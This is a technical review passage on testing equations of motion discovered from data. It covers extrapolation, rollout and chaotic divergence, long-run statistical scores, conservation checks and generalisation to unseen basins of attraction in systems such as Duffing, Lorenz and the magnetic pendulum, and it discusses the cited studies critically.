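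Refitting all constants can remove the test. Let the angular speed be a constant $\omega$ in the first form and $kr^2$ in the second, and suppose that the second is true with $k = 1$. With $\omega$ frozen at 1, the first equation fails at $r = 2$, where the true angular speed is 4. Refitting on that circle gives $\omega = 4$ and a perfect fit. The two forms then differ only at other radii, such as $r = 3$, where the refitted equations predict angular speeds of 4 and 9. A researcher who refits constants should therefore score the equation on runs that were not used for refitting and for which the rival equations still make different predictions. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) builds this requirement into the design by looking for experiments that separate the models even when their constants make them as similar as possible.

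Pagnier and colleagues refit all constants after every round but score each prediction with the constants from the previous round, so the new data cannot influence the prediction they test.

Refitting can also fail for numerical reasons and make a correct form look wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, studied this problem in symbolic regression, where constants inside sines and exponentials create many false minima. They re-examined the equations that one search program had discarded across 129 problems. With better-fitted constants, an average of 22 percent of these would have beaten the equation the program preferred. In a separate test of 200 candidate equations, a standard optimiser run from one starting point fitted substantially worse than the best of four methods in 70 percent of cases. This rate fell to 54.5 percent when the optimiser was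 run from several starting points, and it was 9.5 percent for the researchers' own method. A failure after refitting is therefore convincing only if the researcher has searched thoroughly for the constants.

### Comparisons

An error of 0.1 may be excellent or worthless, depending on what other predictions achieve. The simplest comparison is a persistence forecast, which assumes that the state stays where it started. The table gives the distance between each prediction and the true position at $t = 0.1$, without noise, when (a) is the true system:

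| Prediction | Start at $r = 1.01$ | Start at $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (a), the true equation | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.002 | 0.60 |
| (c) | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| Persistence | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At $r = 1.01$, both wrong equations are about fifty times more accurate than persistence, but at $r = 2$ both are worse than assuming no motion. Beating persistence is a minimum requirement and only weak evidence that an equation is right. The test therefore also needs a rival equation, because a pass supports one equation over another only if the other fails.

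Comparing the equation with a flexible black box, such as a neural ODE trained on the same data, helps show whether the equation extrapolates well because of its form. If the black box predicts the held-out regime equally well, the regime may be too similar to the training data to test the form. If the black box fails while the equation succeeds, the form is the likely reason, provided that the researcher trained the black box competently and from several random starts.

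In simulations, the true equation's prediction error is the noise floor, the error that remains when nothing is wrong with the model. With noise of 0.05 in each coordinate, the true equation misses the measured position by a root-mean-square distance of 0.07. If the prediction also starts from a measured position with the same noise, the floor rises to 0.10. No equation can reliably do better, so the test can't detect a fault in an equation whose error is near the floor. For a real system whose equation is unknown, repeated runs from the same starting state give an estimate of the floor.

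### Scoring predictions or formulas

When the true equation is known, a researcher can also compare the recovered equation with it directly. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) present *ERBench*, a benchmark for programs that recover equations from data, and argue that accuracy within the training range is a misleading measure of discovery. They give the example of an object cooling to room temperature. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of data matches that data closely but then predicts that the object will become colder than the room. An equation found by PySR extrapolates much better.

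Kahlmeyer and colleagues nevertheless decided against out-of-domain accuracy as their main score, because suitable test data are hard to obtain. Their example is $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$, which are indistinguishable at large $x$ when the data are slightly noisy. At $x = 100$, the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, so noise of 1 percent would hide it. The formulas are easier to distinguish at small $x$. At $x = 0.1$, the first gives 0.01 and the second about $-2.3$. Under Step 2, the test would therefore use small $x$, if measurements there are possible.

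ERBench measures how often a program recovers the known formula. It has 10,000 public formulas for development and 1,000 secret ones for evaluation, for which users receive only data. A proposed formula counts as correct if it differs from the true one only by a constant shift or a constant factor. The benchmark checks this numerically at 1,000 random points with every variable between $-100$ and 100, whatever the range of the training data. The recovery score is therefore largely a test of extrapolation, and it has the advantage of using true values without noise.

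The allowance for shifts and factors would be too lenient for equations of motion. Doubling the right-hand sides of (a) makes the state circle twice as fast, and adding a constant to a pendulum's acceleration amounts to applying a constant torque. A test of a mechanistic equation should count both changes as errors.

ERBench also gives partial credit. The Jaccard index is the number of subexpressions that the two formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. For $(x+y)\times z$ and $(x+y)+z$, it is 4/6. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one formula into the other, so lower is better. Four of the results were:

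| Method | Recovered | Jaccard index | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

Linear regression recovered no correct formulas, yet it had the second-best edit distance of all the methods tested because its formulas are short and contain few wrong parts. PySR's index of 0.49 is an average that includes its correct formulas, so it doesn't show, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude, that the incorrect ones share about half their parts with the truth. If the correct formulas scored 1, the incorrect ones averaged only about 0.28, little better than linear regression. Such similarity scores are weak evidence that a program has come close to the mechanism.

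The benchmark also limits how much users can learn about the secret set through repeated testing. It shuffles the problems for each request, scores each request only once and returns only averages. Users can still make further requests.

In *Complex Equation Learner*, Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026) scored programs by numerical error instead of symbolic matching, which they consider brittle because software can't always recognise that two formulas are equivalent. They trained the programs on inputs between $-2$ and 2, then measured the error both there and on inputs with absolute values between 2 and 4. On a ratio of two quadratics, PySR had an average squared error of $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ inside the training range and 2.1 outside it, so the inside score alone would have been misleading. But a test outside the training range is not necessarily harder. On a simpler ratio, the error fell from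 $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ inside to $1.7 \times 10^{-12}$ outside. That function's denominator passes through zero within the training range, where small errors in the constants matter most, and the function changes slowly farther out.

Scores for predictive accuracy and symbolic form can disagree widely. Wang and colleagues report both, counting a form as correct whatever its fitted constants. On the physics problems, 53 percent of the predictions from PySR with their optimiser were within 10 percent of the true value, but only 2 percent of its equations had the right form. An equation with the right form can also predict poorly if its constants are badly fitted. Symbolic matching counts every wrong form as a failure, even the cubic pendulum equation, which is useful at moderate angles.

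Symbolic matching also requires knowing the true equation. Researchers can use it to measure how reliably a method recovers equations from simulated systems, but when they fit an equation to a trained network, they usually have no true equation to compare it with. The evidence for the fitted equation then has to come from its predictions in held-out regimes.

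## Running the equation for longer

The easiest held-out data to collect are later measurements from the same run. A researcher might fit the equation to times 0 to 20, run it to time 100 and compare the result with what the system did. Few researchers do even this. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 methods for finding partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. Of these methods, 27 were scored on prediction accuracy and 23 on recovery of a known equation, but extrapolation received much less attention.

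### What more time adds

A longer run tests an equation under new conditions only if the system reaches new states. On the unit circle, systems (a), (b) and (c) still agree after a million turns, and a single soliton cannot be used to distinguish the Korteweg-de Vries equation from the one-way wave equation, however long the run. Descriptive laws pass longer runs for the same reason. An astronomer who has measured a planet's ellipse and period can predict its position many orbits later without referring to force.

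In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) argue that if a system has only one attractor, even a chaotic one, all its trajectories end up with the same long-run statistics, so predicting a later stretch of the motion is ordinary in-distribution generalisation. They count a prediction as extrapolation when the state lies in a basin of attraction that the training data doesn't cover.

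When a system repeats itself, a long run may prove little about the equation. The researcher can check this by repeating the last recorded cycle indefinitely and using the result as a rival prediction. If that prediction matches the later data as well as the equation does, the extra time gives no reason to prefer the equation.

More time does help when the training data cover only the approach to an attractor. An equation fitted to the first part of the spiral from $r = 2$ in system (c) may settle at the wrong radius, and only a longer run would show it. A longer run also helps when an effect is too slow to notice during training. Suppose friction reduces a pendulum's swing by 0.1 percent each cycle. Over five cycles the loss is 0.5 percent, which noise could hide, but after 1,000 cycles only 37 percent of the swing is left. An equation without friction would still predict the full swing.

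A wrong equation can also look accurate over a long run. Mathevon and colleagues simulated Burgers' equation, $u_t = -uu_x + 0.05u_{xx}$, in which a wave steepens while diffusion smooths it out. They gave two programs data from times 0 to 2. PDE-FIND, which applies the same kind of regression as SINDy to partial differential equations, found both true terms and three spurious ones. DeepMoD, which first fits a neural network to the data, found both true terms and four spurious ones, and its coefficients were slightly worse. Yet when the researchers ran both equations to time 40, DeepMoD's had an average squared error of 0.016 and PDE-FIND's had one of 0.237.

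The likely reason is the sign of one spurious term. DeepMoD's equation contains $-0.0123\,tu$, which damps the wave increasingly over time, and PDE-FIND's contains $+0.0078\,tu$, which amplifies it. The true wave decays in this simulation, so an equation that damps it too quickly still ends up close to the right answer. Mathevon and colleagues reject both equations without the rollout, because a law of this kind should not depend explicitly on time.

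### Correct equations that fail point by point

An equation of the right form can also fail when it is run for longer. If an equation for an oscillator is correct except that its frequency is 0.1 percent too high, its prediction gains a thousandth of a cycle on the true motion in every cycle. After about 16 cycles, the largest error is a tenth of the amplitude. After 500 cycles, the prediction is half a cycle out and puts the oscillator on the left whenever it is on the right. Its root-mean-square error is then twice that of a forecast that the oscillator stays at the centre. After 1,000 cycles, the prediction coincides with the true motion again.

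In a chaotic system, even an equation with perfect constants fails. The standard example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

$$\dot x = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \beta z$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. Its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, is about 0.9 per unit of time. An error of one millionth in the starting state therefore grows roughly as $10^{-6}e^{0.9t}$ and reaches order one at

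$$t = \frac{\ln 10^6}{0.9} \approx 15$$

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely postpones the failure by only about 8 units of time. Errors in the constants have a similar effect to errors in the starting state, since they push the prediction slightly off course at every step. Poggi, Martens and colleagues (2026) write in *Equation free data-driven modelling of chaotic processes* that a small change in a parameter may even turn a chaotic model into a cyclic one.

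Mathevon and colleagues give an example of what this does to a comparison between equations. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, $u_t = -uu_x - u_{xx} - u_{xxxx}$, produces chaotic patterns in space and time. They wrote down two imperfect versions. The first has the right terms, with coefficients 1 to 2 percent too small. The second has coefficients 10 to 15 percent too small and two small spurious terms. The table gives the squared error of each rollout, averaged from the start up to the time shown:

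| Run until | First version | Second version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.817 | 16.6 | 20 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 38.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 36.8 | 55.4 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 48.3 | 61.1 | 1.3 |

Mathevon and colleagues conclude that small errors in an equation can ruin its long-term predictions and that rollout error should play a crucial role in evaluation. The first conclusion is sound, but the table is also evidence against using rollout error at long times, because the run to time 50 separates the two versions far better than the run to 300. Once a chaotic rollout has diverged from the true trajectory, its error depends mostly on how widely the system's states vary and hardly at all on how good the equation is.

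### Fifty versions of one wave equation

In the same study, Mathevon and colleagues tested how well errors inside the training period predict errors after it. They simulated two solitons under the Korteweg-de Vries equation from time 0 to 20 and gave PDE-FIND 6,966 data points from the simulation. They fitted the equation 50 times, each time with a different regularisation penalty on large coefficients (between 0 and 0.015). They then ran the 50 resulting equations to times 20, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

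The relationships appear as plotted curves, without correlation coefficients. Up to time 20, the end of the training period, equations with a small error in their coefficients also had a small rollout error, most clearly for coefficient errors up to 0.02, as did equations with a normalised prediction error up to 0.07. Beyond time 20, the rollout error rose quickly even for equations that scored very well on the other two measures. Starting from a different wave also raised the error considerably, even within the original 20 units of time.

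It is less clear what the rise in error implies about mechanism. The Korteweg-de Vries equation is not chaotic, but its predicted solitons can still get out of step with the true ones, as the oscillator does. Suppose a fit makes both coefficients 1 percent too small. The equation has the right form, and its solution is the true one slowed by 1 percent. A hump that should move at speed 1 is 0.2 units behind at time 20 and a full unit behind at time 100, and its squared error grows about 24-fold between those times. A spurious term could produce the same increase, and the rollout error would not show whether the form or the coefficients were wrong. All 50 equations also came from one program and one simulated recording, so they are closer to a single case examined in detail than to 50 independent trials.

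### Valid prediction time

One remedy is to measure how long a prediction stays accurate. The natural unit of time for a chaotic system is the Lyapunov time, which is one divided by the largest Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz system, it is about 1.1 time units. Small errors grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in each Lyapunov time. This unit puts fast and slow systems on the same scale. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026), for instance, reports errors at one and five Lyapunov times for every system it studies.

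The valid prediction time is the time at which the error first exceeds a chosen threshold. *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems* (2026) counts the Lyapunov times until the prediction is more than one standardised unit from the true trajectory. It also used this score to choose each method's settings, on five systems that it left out of the evaluation.

Error in the starting measurement limits the maximum score. If the initial error is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, even the true equation lasts only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ Lyapunov times, which is 4.6 for an error of 1 percent and 13.8 for one millionth. An equation that lasts 4.5 Lyapunov times from a measured initial state may therefore be as good as the data can show, while the same score in a noise-free simulation would indicate a clear fault in the equation.

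### Where the state spends its time

After the valid prediction time, the researcher can still compare long-run statistics. The occupation measure gives the share of time that a trajectory spends in each part of state space. For a region $B$ and a run of length $T$,

$$\mu_T(B) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathbb{1}_B(x(t))\,dt$$

where $\mathbb{1}_B$ is one while the state is in $B$ and zero otherwise. An oscillator, for example, spends a third of its time within half an amplitude of the centre, whatever its frequency. The equation with the 0.1 percent error gets these shares right however far out of step it is. In many chaotic systems, as Poggi and colleagues explain, long-run averages are the same from almost every starting state, so the predicted and measured runs need not stay together either.

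A second quantity measures how far apart two occupation measures are. The Wasserstein distance is, in the loose description of *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025), the cost of reshaping one distribution into the other by moving its mass. On a line it is easy to compute. One takes equally many states from each run, sorts both lists, pairs them off in order and averages the gaps. With several variables, researchers often use the sliced version, which projects all the states onto a random direction, computes the distance along that line and averages over many directions:

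$$SW_1(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[W_1(\mu_\xi, \nu_\xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is the direction, $\mu_\xi$ and $\nu_\xi$ are the projected distributions, and $W_1$ is the one-dimensional distance between them. Göring and colleagues use this score instead of squared error, which they consider unsuitable because tiny uncertainties make it large even for a perfect model. Averaging over directions can understate a fault that affects only one variable. For that case, *Optimizing Reservoir Computing for Reconstructing Ergodic Properties* (2026) describes a variant that uses the largest distance over all directions instead of the average.

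For the circle systems, this score detects a difference in where the trajectories end up but not in how fast they go round. From $r = 2$, system (a) stays on the circle of radius 2 and system (c) ends up on the unit circle. The sliced distance between their long-run occupation measures is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. The distance between (a) and (b) is zero because both spend their time evenly around the circle of radius 2, although (b) goes round four times as fast.

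The score misses the difference because the occupation measure discards the order of the states. *Double projection* therefore also compares how the motion is distributed over frequencies, which would separate (a) from (b). Göring and colleagues also require that the Lyapunov exponents all match the true ones in sign, that the largest be within a tolerance of its true value, and that the two attractors lie close together in state space.

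The way researchers sample the states also matters. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), which studies transformers, discards the first 1,024 steps of each run to exclude the path towards the attractor, then compares the next 512. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) instead takes 14,778 starting states and compares the whole collection at each of several fixed horizons. Either way, two finite recordings of the same system will differ somewhat, so the distance between two stretches of real data is the fairest noise floor.

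Some methods fit models by matching these statistics directly, as *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) does for two Lorenz systems. For a model fitted this way, a good match on the training attractor is not a held-out result. If an equation was fitted another way, a match still shows only that the equation reproduces the attractor. For example, (a) and (c) have identical occupation measures on the unit circle.

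### Conserved quantities

Energy stays constant in a system without friction or outside forcing, so a researcher can check whether it also stays constant in the rollout. Unlike the other checks, this one needs no later measurements, only a formula for the conserved quantity, so it can cover any starting state and any length of run. Errors in timing do not affect it. Mathevon and colleagues propose a protocol for newly discovered equations in which violating a known physical property is enough to reject an equation before anyone measures its prediction error.

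But a drift can come from the numerical solver. With steps of 0.01, Euler's method, the simplest solver, increases the radius in system (a) from 1 to 1.65 by time 100, although the equation conserves the radius exactly. Halving the step reduces the final radius to 1.28. Repeating the run with smaller steps shows whether the solver is causing the drift. Both versions of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation passed this kind of check, so the check did not help choose between them.

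Failing the energy check is stronger evidence against a model than passing it is in the model's favor. A persistence forecast, which predicts that the state never changes, conserves energy exactly. System (b) conserves $r^2$ but has the wrong speed at every radius except 1. For a planet, energy and angular momentum together determine the size and shape of the ellipse, but a model could conserve both and still turn the ellipse in its plane or move the planet along it at the wrong rate.

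It also matters which energy the researcher checks. The cubic pendulum equation conserves its own energy, in which $\theta^2/2 - \theta^4/24$ replaces $1 - \cos\theta$. In a rollout released from rest at 90 degrees, the true energy is 2 percent lower at the bottom of the swing than at the top. This gap does not grow over later swings, so running for longer does not make the fault easier to see.

The difference between a model's own energy and the true one can be much larger in neural networks. Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, trained networks to predict the next state of small frictionless systems and computed how many steps each could provably stay near the correct energy. If one step changes the true energy by at most $\delta$, then $n$ steps change it by at most $n\delta$. The guaranteed number of steps is

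$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{m\varepsilon - \varepsilon_0}{\delta} \right\rfloor$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance from the states with the correct energy, $m$ is the smallest slope of the energy near those states and $\varepsilon_0$ is the energy error at the start. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the distance between chaotic trajectories grows exponentially. Energy can therefore remain a usable check long after the predicted positions have become worthless.

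Some of the networks were constrained to be symplectic, a geometric property of frictionless mechanics that keeps energy errors small over long runs. When Wang gave the networks the true positions and momenta of two bodies under gravity, the symplectic networks had a guaranteed horizon of at least one step in all five training runs, and the unconstrained ones in none. The change per step in energy and angular momentum, on a standardised scale, was 0.069 for the symplectic networks and 0.452 for the unconstrained ones. The guaranteed horizons were still very short, from one step at a tolerance of 1 to six steps at a tolerance of 4.

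The advantage disappeared when the networks first had to encode their observations in internal variables. The symplectic networks' horizons were only 3 to 4 percent longer than those of the unconstrained networks on a pendulum, and shorter on an oscillator with two resting positions. The symplectic constraint makes a network conserve some energy-like function of its internal variables, but that function need not be the physical energy. In the two-body problem, a symplectic network kept this function constant to within 0.034 per step, but the function did not match the true energy and angular momentum, and there was no guaranteed horizon.

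Wang got better results with a looser method, training networks to find a quantity that stays constant along both the real data and the rollout, then checking how closely it followed the physical energy. Horizons were about 1.3 times as long as the unconstrained networks' on the pendulum and 2.3 times as long on the oscillator with two resting positions, and they improved in seven of eight runs on each system. The method gave no gain on an ordinary linear oscillator. When the networks were given only images of the system, they had a guaranteed horizon in nine of ten runs with the learned quantity and four of ten without it. Wang excluded up to 2.3 percent of the states from this test because the network could not decode them reliably.

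These are small systems with known energies, and Wang makes no claim about larger systems or long horizons. The experiments do support testing a trained network by converting its internal state back to positions and velocities and computing the physical energy from those.

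## Starting from unseen states

Another way to test an equation is to start it from a state that the training data do not contain. This test is easier if the data cover that state's basin of attraction, because the new trajectory soon joins motion that the equation already fits. It is harder if the state lies in a different basin, where the trajectory settles on an attractor that had no influence on the fit.

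### Missing the second well

A system with one variable and two stable resting points shows the difference:

$$\dot x = x - x^3$$

The state settles at $-1$ from any negative start and at $1$ from any positive one. Suppose a researcher records only small disturbances around $-1$. The linear equation $\dot x = -2(x+1)$ fits these data almost as well as the true equation. From a start at $-1.5$, both equations predict a return to $-1$, differing only in its speed. From $0.5$, the true state moves to $1$, but the linear equation predicts that it moves to $-1$.

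Noise-free recordings of the whole left basin would rule out the linear equation, but other wrong equations would still fit. One of them matches the true equation up to zero and is $\dot x = x - x^2/2$ beyond it, with the two pieces having the same value and slope at zero. It reproduces every trajectory from a negative start exactly, but it places the right-hand resting point at 2 instead of 1. The researcher can reject it only by assuming more about the equation, for instance that a single polynomial holds everywhere.

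Systems with several attractors are common in neuroscience, ecology and climate science. But Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on reconstructing dynamical systems from data and found that only three used such a system as a benchmark.

### Scoring a prediction across basins

Göring and colleagues treat the basins that the data cover as training domains and the others as test domains. They define two errors, each comparing the fitted model's long-run motion with the true system's.

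The statistical error measures how far apart the two motions are. From each of $K$ starting states on a grid, the researcher runs both systems and computes the sliced Wasserstein distance between their occupation measures, $\mu_k$ for the true system and $\nu_k$ for the model. The error is the average:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{stat}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} SW_1(\mu_k, \nu_k)$$

The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up with the wrong kind of motion or in the wrong place. A starting state counts as correct only if it meets the three conditions from the previous section, which work as follows:

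1. The Lyapunov exponents of the two attractors have the same signs. A resting point has only negative exponents, a closed loop has one that is zero, and a chaotic attractor has at least one that is positive.
2. The largest exponents differ by less than 25 percent.
3. The two attractors lie close together. The measure is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either attractor lies from the other attractor.

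Suppose the starting states in the double well are spread evenly from $-2$ to 2 and the model is the linear equation. The model is correct for every negative start. From a positive start, the true system settles at 1 and the model at $-1$. Both resting points have a Lyapunov exponent of $-2$, so the first two conditions hold, but the third fails because the attractors are 2 apart. The topological error is therefore 0.5. The long-run statistical error is 1, the average of 0 for the negative starts and 2 for the positive ones.

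Göring and colleagues prove that if a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. An attractor that exists only in the model adds to the errors in the same way. Missing a small basin therefore adds little to either error. If the border between the wells were at 1.6 instead of zero, a model that missed the right-hand well would have a topological error of only 0.1. Scoring each basin separately stops large basins from outweighing small ones. However, the statistical error also depends on how far the missed attractor is from the one the model predicts, so missing a nearby attractor adds little to it even when basins are scored separately.

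### What data from one basin can determine

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every candidate model with zero error in the training basins also has zero error in the other basins. Whether a problem is strictly learnable therefore depends on the class of candidate models.

For SINDy, the candidates are all linear combinations of its library terms. The problem is strictly learnable if the library contains the true terms and there is at least one training trajectory along which no nontrivial combination of library terms is zero throughout. That single trajectory, from one basin, then determines the equation everywhere. This applies the uniqueness criterion of Scholl and colleagues to unseen basins.

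The unit circle violates the condition. With polynomials up to third order, three independent combinations vanish on it: $1-r^2$, $x(1-r^2)$ and $y(1-r^2)$. The last two are the terms that distinguish system (c) from system (a). A researcher can check for such combinations before fitting, using the kind of moment matrix that Gallo and colleagues computed. Göring and colleagues show the effect in a system with two closed orbits, one of them the unit circle. SINDy recovered the whole vector field from a trajectory on the other orbit but recovered the wrong one from the circle, even though its library contained every true term.

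For black-box methods, the class of candidates is much larger. Göring and colleagues take it to be all vector fields with continuous first derivatives, and they assume that trajectories in the unseen basin do not wander through every part of it. Under these assumptions, the problem is not strictly learnable. The proof constructs wrong models that fit perfectly:

1. Take the true vector field $f$ and choose a small patch of the unseen basin, away from its attractor.
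2. Choose another vector field $s$ that flows to a resting point inside the patch.
3. Choose a smooth function $\Lambda$ that equals one in the middle of the patch and zero outside it.
4. Blend the two fields into $g = f + \Lambda\,(s - f)$.

The new field $g$ equals $f$ throughout the training basin, so its error there is zero. In the unseen basin, it has an attractor that the true system lacks. Moving the resting point around the patch gives infinitely many such models. No amount of data from the training basin can exclude them, and neither can a different loss function.

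Göring and colleagues conclude that black-box methods without suitable structural assumptions generally cannot learn a model that generalises to unseen basins. Their proof does not fully establish this, because it shows that some wrong models fit the data but not that training will select one. The same construction would work in any gap between training trajectories within a known basin, yet networks often predict well there. Only experiments can show which models the usual training methods produce.

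### Experiments with two attractors

The main experiment of Göring and colleagues used the Duffing system:

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -\tfrac{1}{2}y + x - \tfrac{1}{10}x^3$$

The system behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys, at $x \approx \pm 3.16$, and a hill between them at zero. The researchers trained three kinds of black-box model, 50 times each, on four trajectories that all ended in the same valley. The three kinds were a neural ODE, a recurrent network, and a reservoir computer, which is a recurrent network with fixed random connections where training adjusts only a linear readout of the network's state. All three matched the training trajectories but failed to generalise to trajectories that end in the other valley.

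The networks were large enough to represent both valleys. When the researchers included data from both basins, the statistical errors were small:

| Model trained on both basins | Duffing | Lorenz-like system |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir computer | 0.0027 | 0.131 |
| Neural ODE | 0.0021 | 0.133 |
| Recurrent network | 0.0014 | 0.064 |

On the Duffing system, a model that sent every starting state to the same valley would have an error hundreds of times larger. More data from one basin did not help. The recurrent network's errors levelled off at high values however many trajectories the researchers added.

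The Lorenz-like system in the table has three variables and two separate chaotic attractors. Here too, every black-box model trained on one basin failed on the other, and the neural ODEs diverged for many of the starting states.

SINDy recovered both basins of each system from data in only one of them when its library included polynomials up to third order for Duffing and second order for the Lorenz-like system. When the library lacked the cubic term, the Duffing equation it found was correct only locally. The Duffing system has three resting points, two stable and one unstable, where the force on a motionless object is zero. A quadratic force is zero at two positions at most, so a library that stops at squares cannot produce the second stable resting point, whatever the coefficients.

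The networks failed partly because of how they are trained. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that already predicted both Duffing basins well and trained them further on data from only one. The error in that basin hardly changed, while the error in the other rose about 20-fold. They repeated the test on the Lorenz-like system and on a six-variable version of Lorenz-96 with two chaotic attractors, and the networks again lost the second attractor. Training on one basin therefore moved the networks away from a correct solution they already had, rather than just leaving the other basin undetermined.

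Initialisation also matters. With the small random weights that researchers normally use, every untrained network in the sample had a single resting point. Larger weights produced more varied attractors, but those networks were almost impossible to train.

### Terms that are almost right

These experiments compared libraries that contained the true terms with one that lacked an essential term. In practice, a library may contain terms that are close to the true ones. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, tested this case on a magnetic pendulum, an iron bob that swings above three magnets at the corners of a triangle with sides of length one. Friction eventually brings the bob to rest over one of the magnets, and the task is to predict which. With $\mathbf{q}$ for the bob's horizontal position, the equation of motion is

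$$\ddot{\mathbf{q}} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{q}}{d_j^{\,3}} - b\,\dot{\mathbf{q}} - \omega_0^2\,\mathbf{q}$$

where $\mathbf{p}_j$ is the position of magnet $j$, $d_j$ the bob's distance from it, $b$ the friction and $\omega_0$ the pendulum's natural frequency. The bob often swings erratically before it settles, so the three basins are finely interwoven, and a small change in the starting position can change the outcome.

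The method they used, next-generation reservoir computing, has no network. Like SINDy, it fits coefficients to a library of chosen terms, but it predicts the change over a short time step, may use a few past states as well as the present one and makes no attempt to keep the number of terms small. The researchers released the bob from rest at many positions and counted how often the model predicted the correct magnet:

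| Nonlinear terms in the library | Correct magnet |
|---|---|
| Polynomials up to fifth order | Most predictions diverge |
| 1,000 bell-shaped functions at random positions | 53.4% |
| The exact magnetic forces | 98.6% |
| The exact forces, fitted to a single trajectory | 85.0% |
| The exact forces, with the magnets misplaced by 0.01 | Below 50% |

Random guessing picks the right magnet 33.3 percent of the time. The models with bell-shaped functions fitted the training data almost perfectly, with a typical error per step of 0.0005, but they and the other models often predicted the wrong magnet even for starting states from their own training data. The training error measures single steps, each starting from the true state, whereas in a rollout the errors accumulate until they push the predicted bob into another basin.

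The 85 percent score is consistent with the theorem on libraries, since the single trajectory came from one basin. Accuracy rose above 98 percent with a finer time step and more samples from that trajectory.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Most physicists would say that an equation with magnets misplaced by 1 percent has the right form and slightly wrong constants. The regression cannot correct these constants, because it adjusts only the coefficient in front of each term and the magnets' coordinates are inside the terms. SINDy has the same limitation, while symbolic regression can fit constants inside a term. Because the basins are interwoven, a small error in the constants can change which magnet the equation predicts. To separate errors in form from errors in constants, a researcher can run the true equation with its constants shifted by their measurement uncertainty.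 If it also predicts the wrong magnet half the time, the basin score is weak evidence about the form of an equation.

Complicated basins are only part of the problem. When Zhang and Cornelius simplified the basins by raising the bob farther above the magnets, the bell-shaped functions did much better, but the polynomials still failed. They also tested a ring of nine oscillators with simple basins, in which neighbouring oscillators $i$ and $j$ interact through $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. Predictions from a library with sines and cosines of each angle were no better than guessing, while those from the exact terms were right more than 99 percent of the time. The library looked well suited to the system, but it could not express the interaction, which equals $\sin\theta_i\cos\theta_j - \cos\theta_i\sin\theta_j$, because it contained all four factors but not their products.

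Ordinary reservoir computers don't need a library, but before making a prediction, they must follow the true trajectory for a while so that their internal states can adjust. Zhang and Cornelius trained 100 of them on one trajectory of the pendulum and tested whether they could reproduce that same trajectory. They succeeded only after following it for about six units of time. Almost nothing was left to predict by then, because the bob was about to lose the energy it needed to leave its magnet.

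### New starts with familiar motion

Black-box models do better from an unseen starting state when it leads to motion like that in the training data. Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, trained a neural ODE on noisy simulations of a pole hinged to a cart, whose starting angles and speeds lay within a limited rectangle. They mapped the prediction error over a wider range. In some areas outside the rectangle, the error was as low as inside it, and these areas tended to lie on the same paths through state space as the training data.

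Such a start is new only in a limited sense, because if a training trajectory passes through or near that state, the data already show what happens next. The result is still useful for planning experiments, and Ioannou and colleagues advise collecting varied motion instead of many starting states that lead to similar motion.

Their second system was a model of how bacteria adjust when the quality of their nutrients changes. They trained a neural ODE on two increases in quality, and it predicted the response to a decrease with an error below 5 percent. This is a better example of generalisation, because the state approached its final value from a side the training data did not cover. But all the runs ended at the same nutrient quality and so at the same steady state. The test therefore covered a new part of a known basin and does not contradict the results on unseen basins.

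### Black boxes that reached an unseen basin

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) provide stronger counter-evidence in *Learning Beyond Experience*. They trained reservoir computers on the same Duffing system with the same constants, using ten trajectories that all ended in the left valley. They started each prediction with the first ten observations of the new trajectory. In one example, the model predicted the correct valley for 35 of 36 starting states drawn from both basins, missing only one from the basin with no training trajectories. On a finer grid of starting states, its errors were concentrated near the border between the basins.

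This conflicts with the failure of the reservoir computers that Göring and colleagues trained, but several differences in method might explain the discrepancy. Norton and colleagues used more trajectories, added noise to the training data and penalised large weights in the readout. Göring and colleagues supplied only one observation at the start of each prediction, to keep the comparison with the other models fair.

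The range of the training data also mattered. Norton and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities from a square centered on the origin. When the square extended at least about 7 from the origin along each axis, models trained on one basin predicted the outcomes about as well as models trained on both. When it extended only to 4, the model missed the right-hand valley and predicted a nonexistent attractor near $x = 1.11$.

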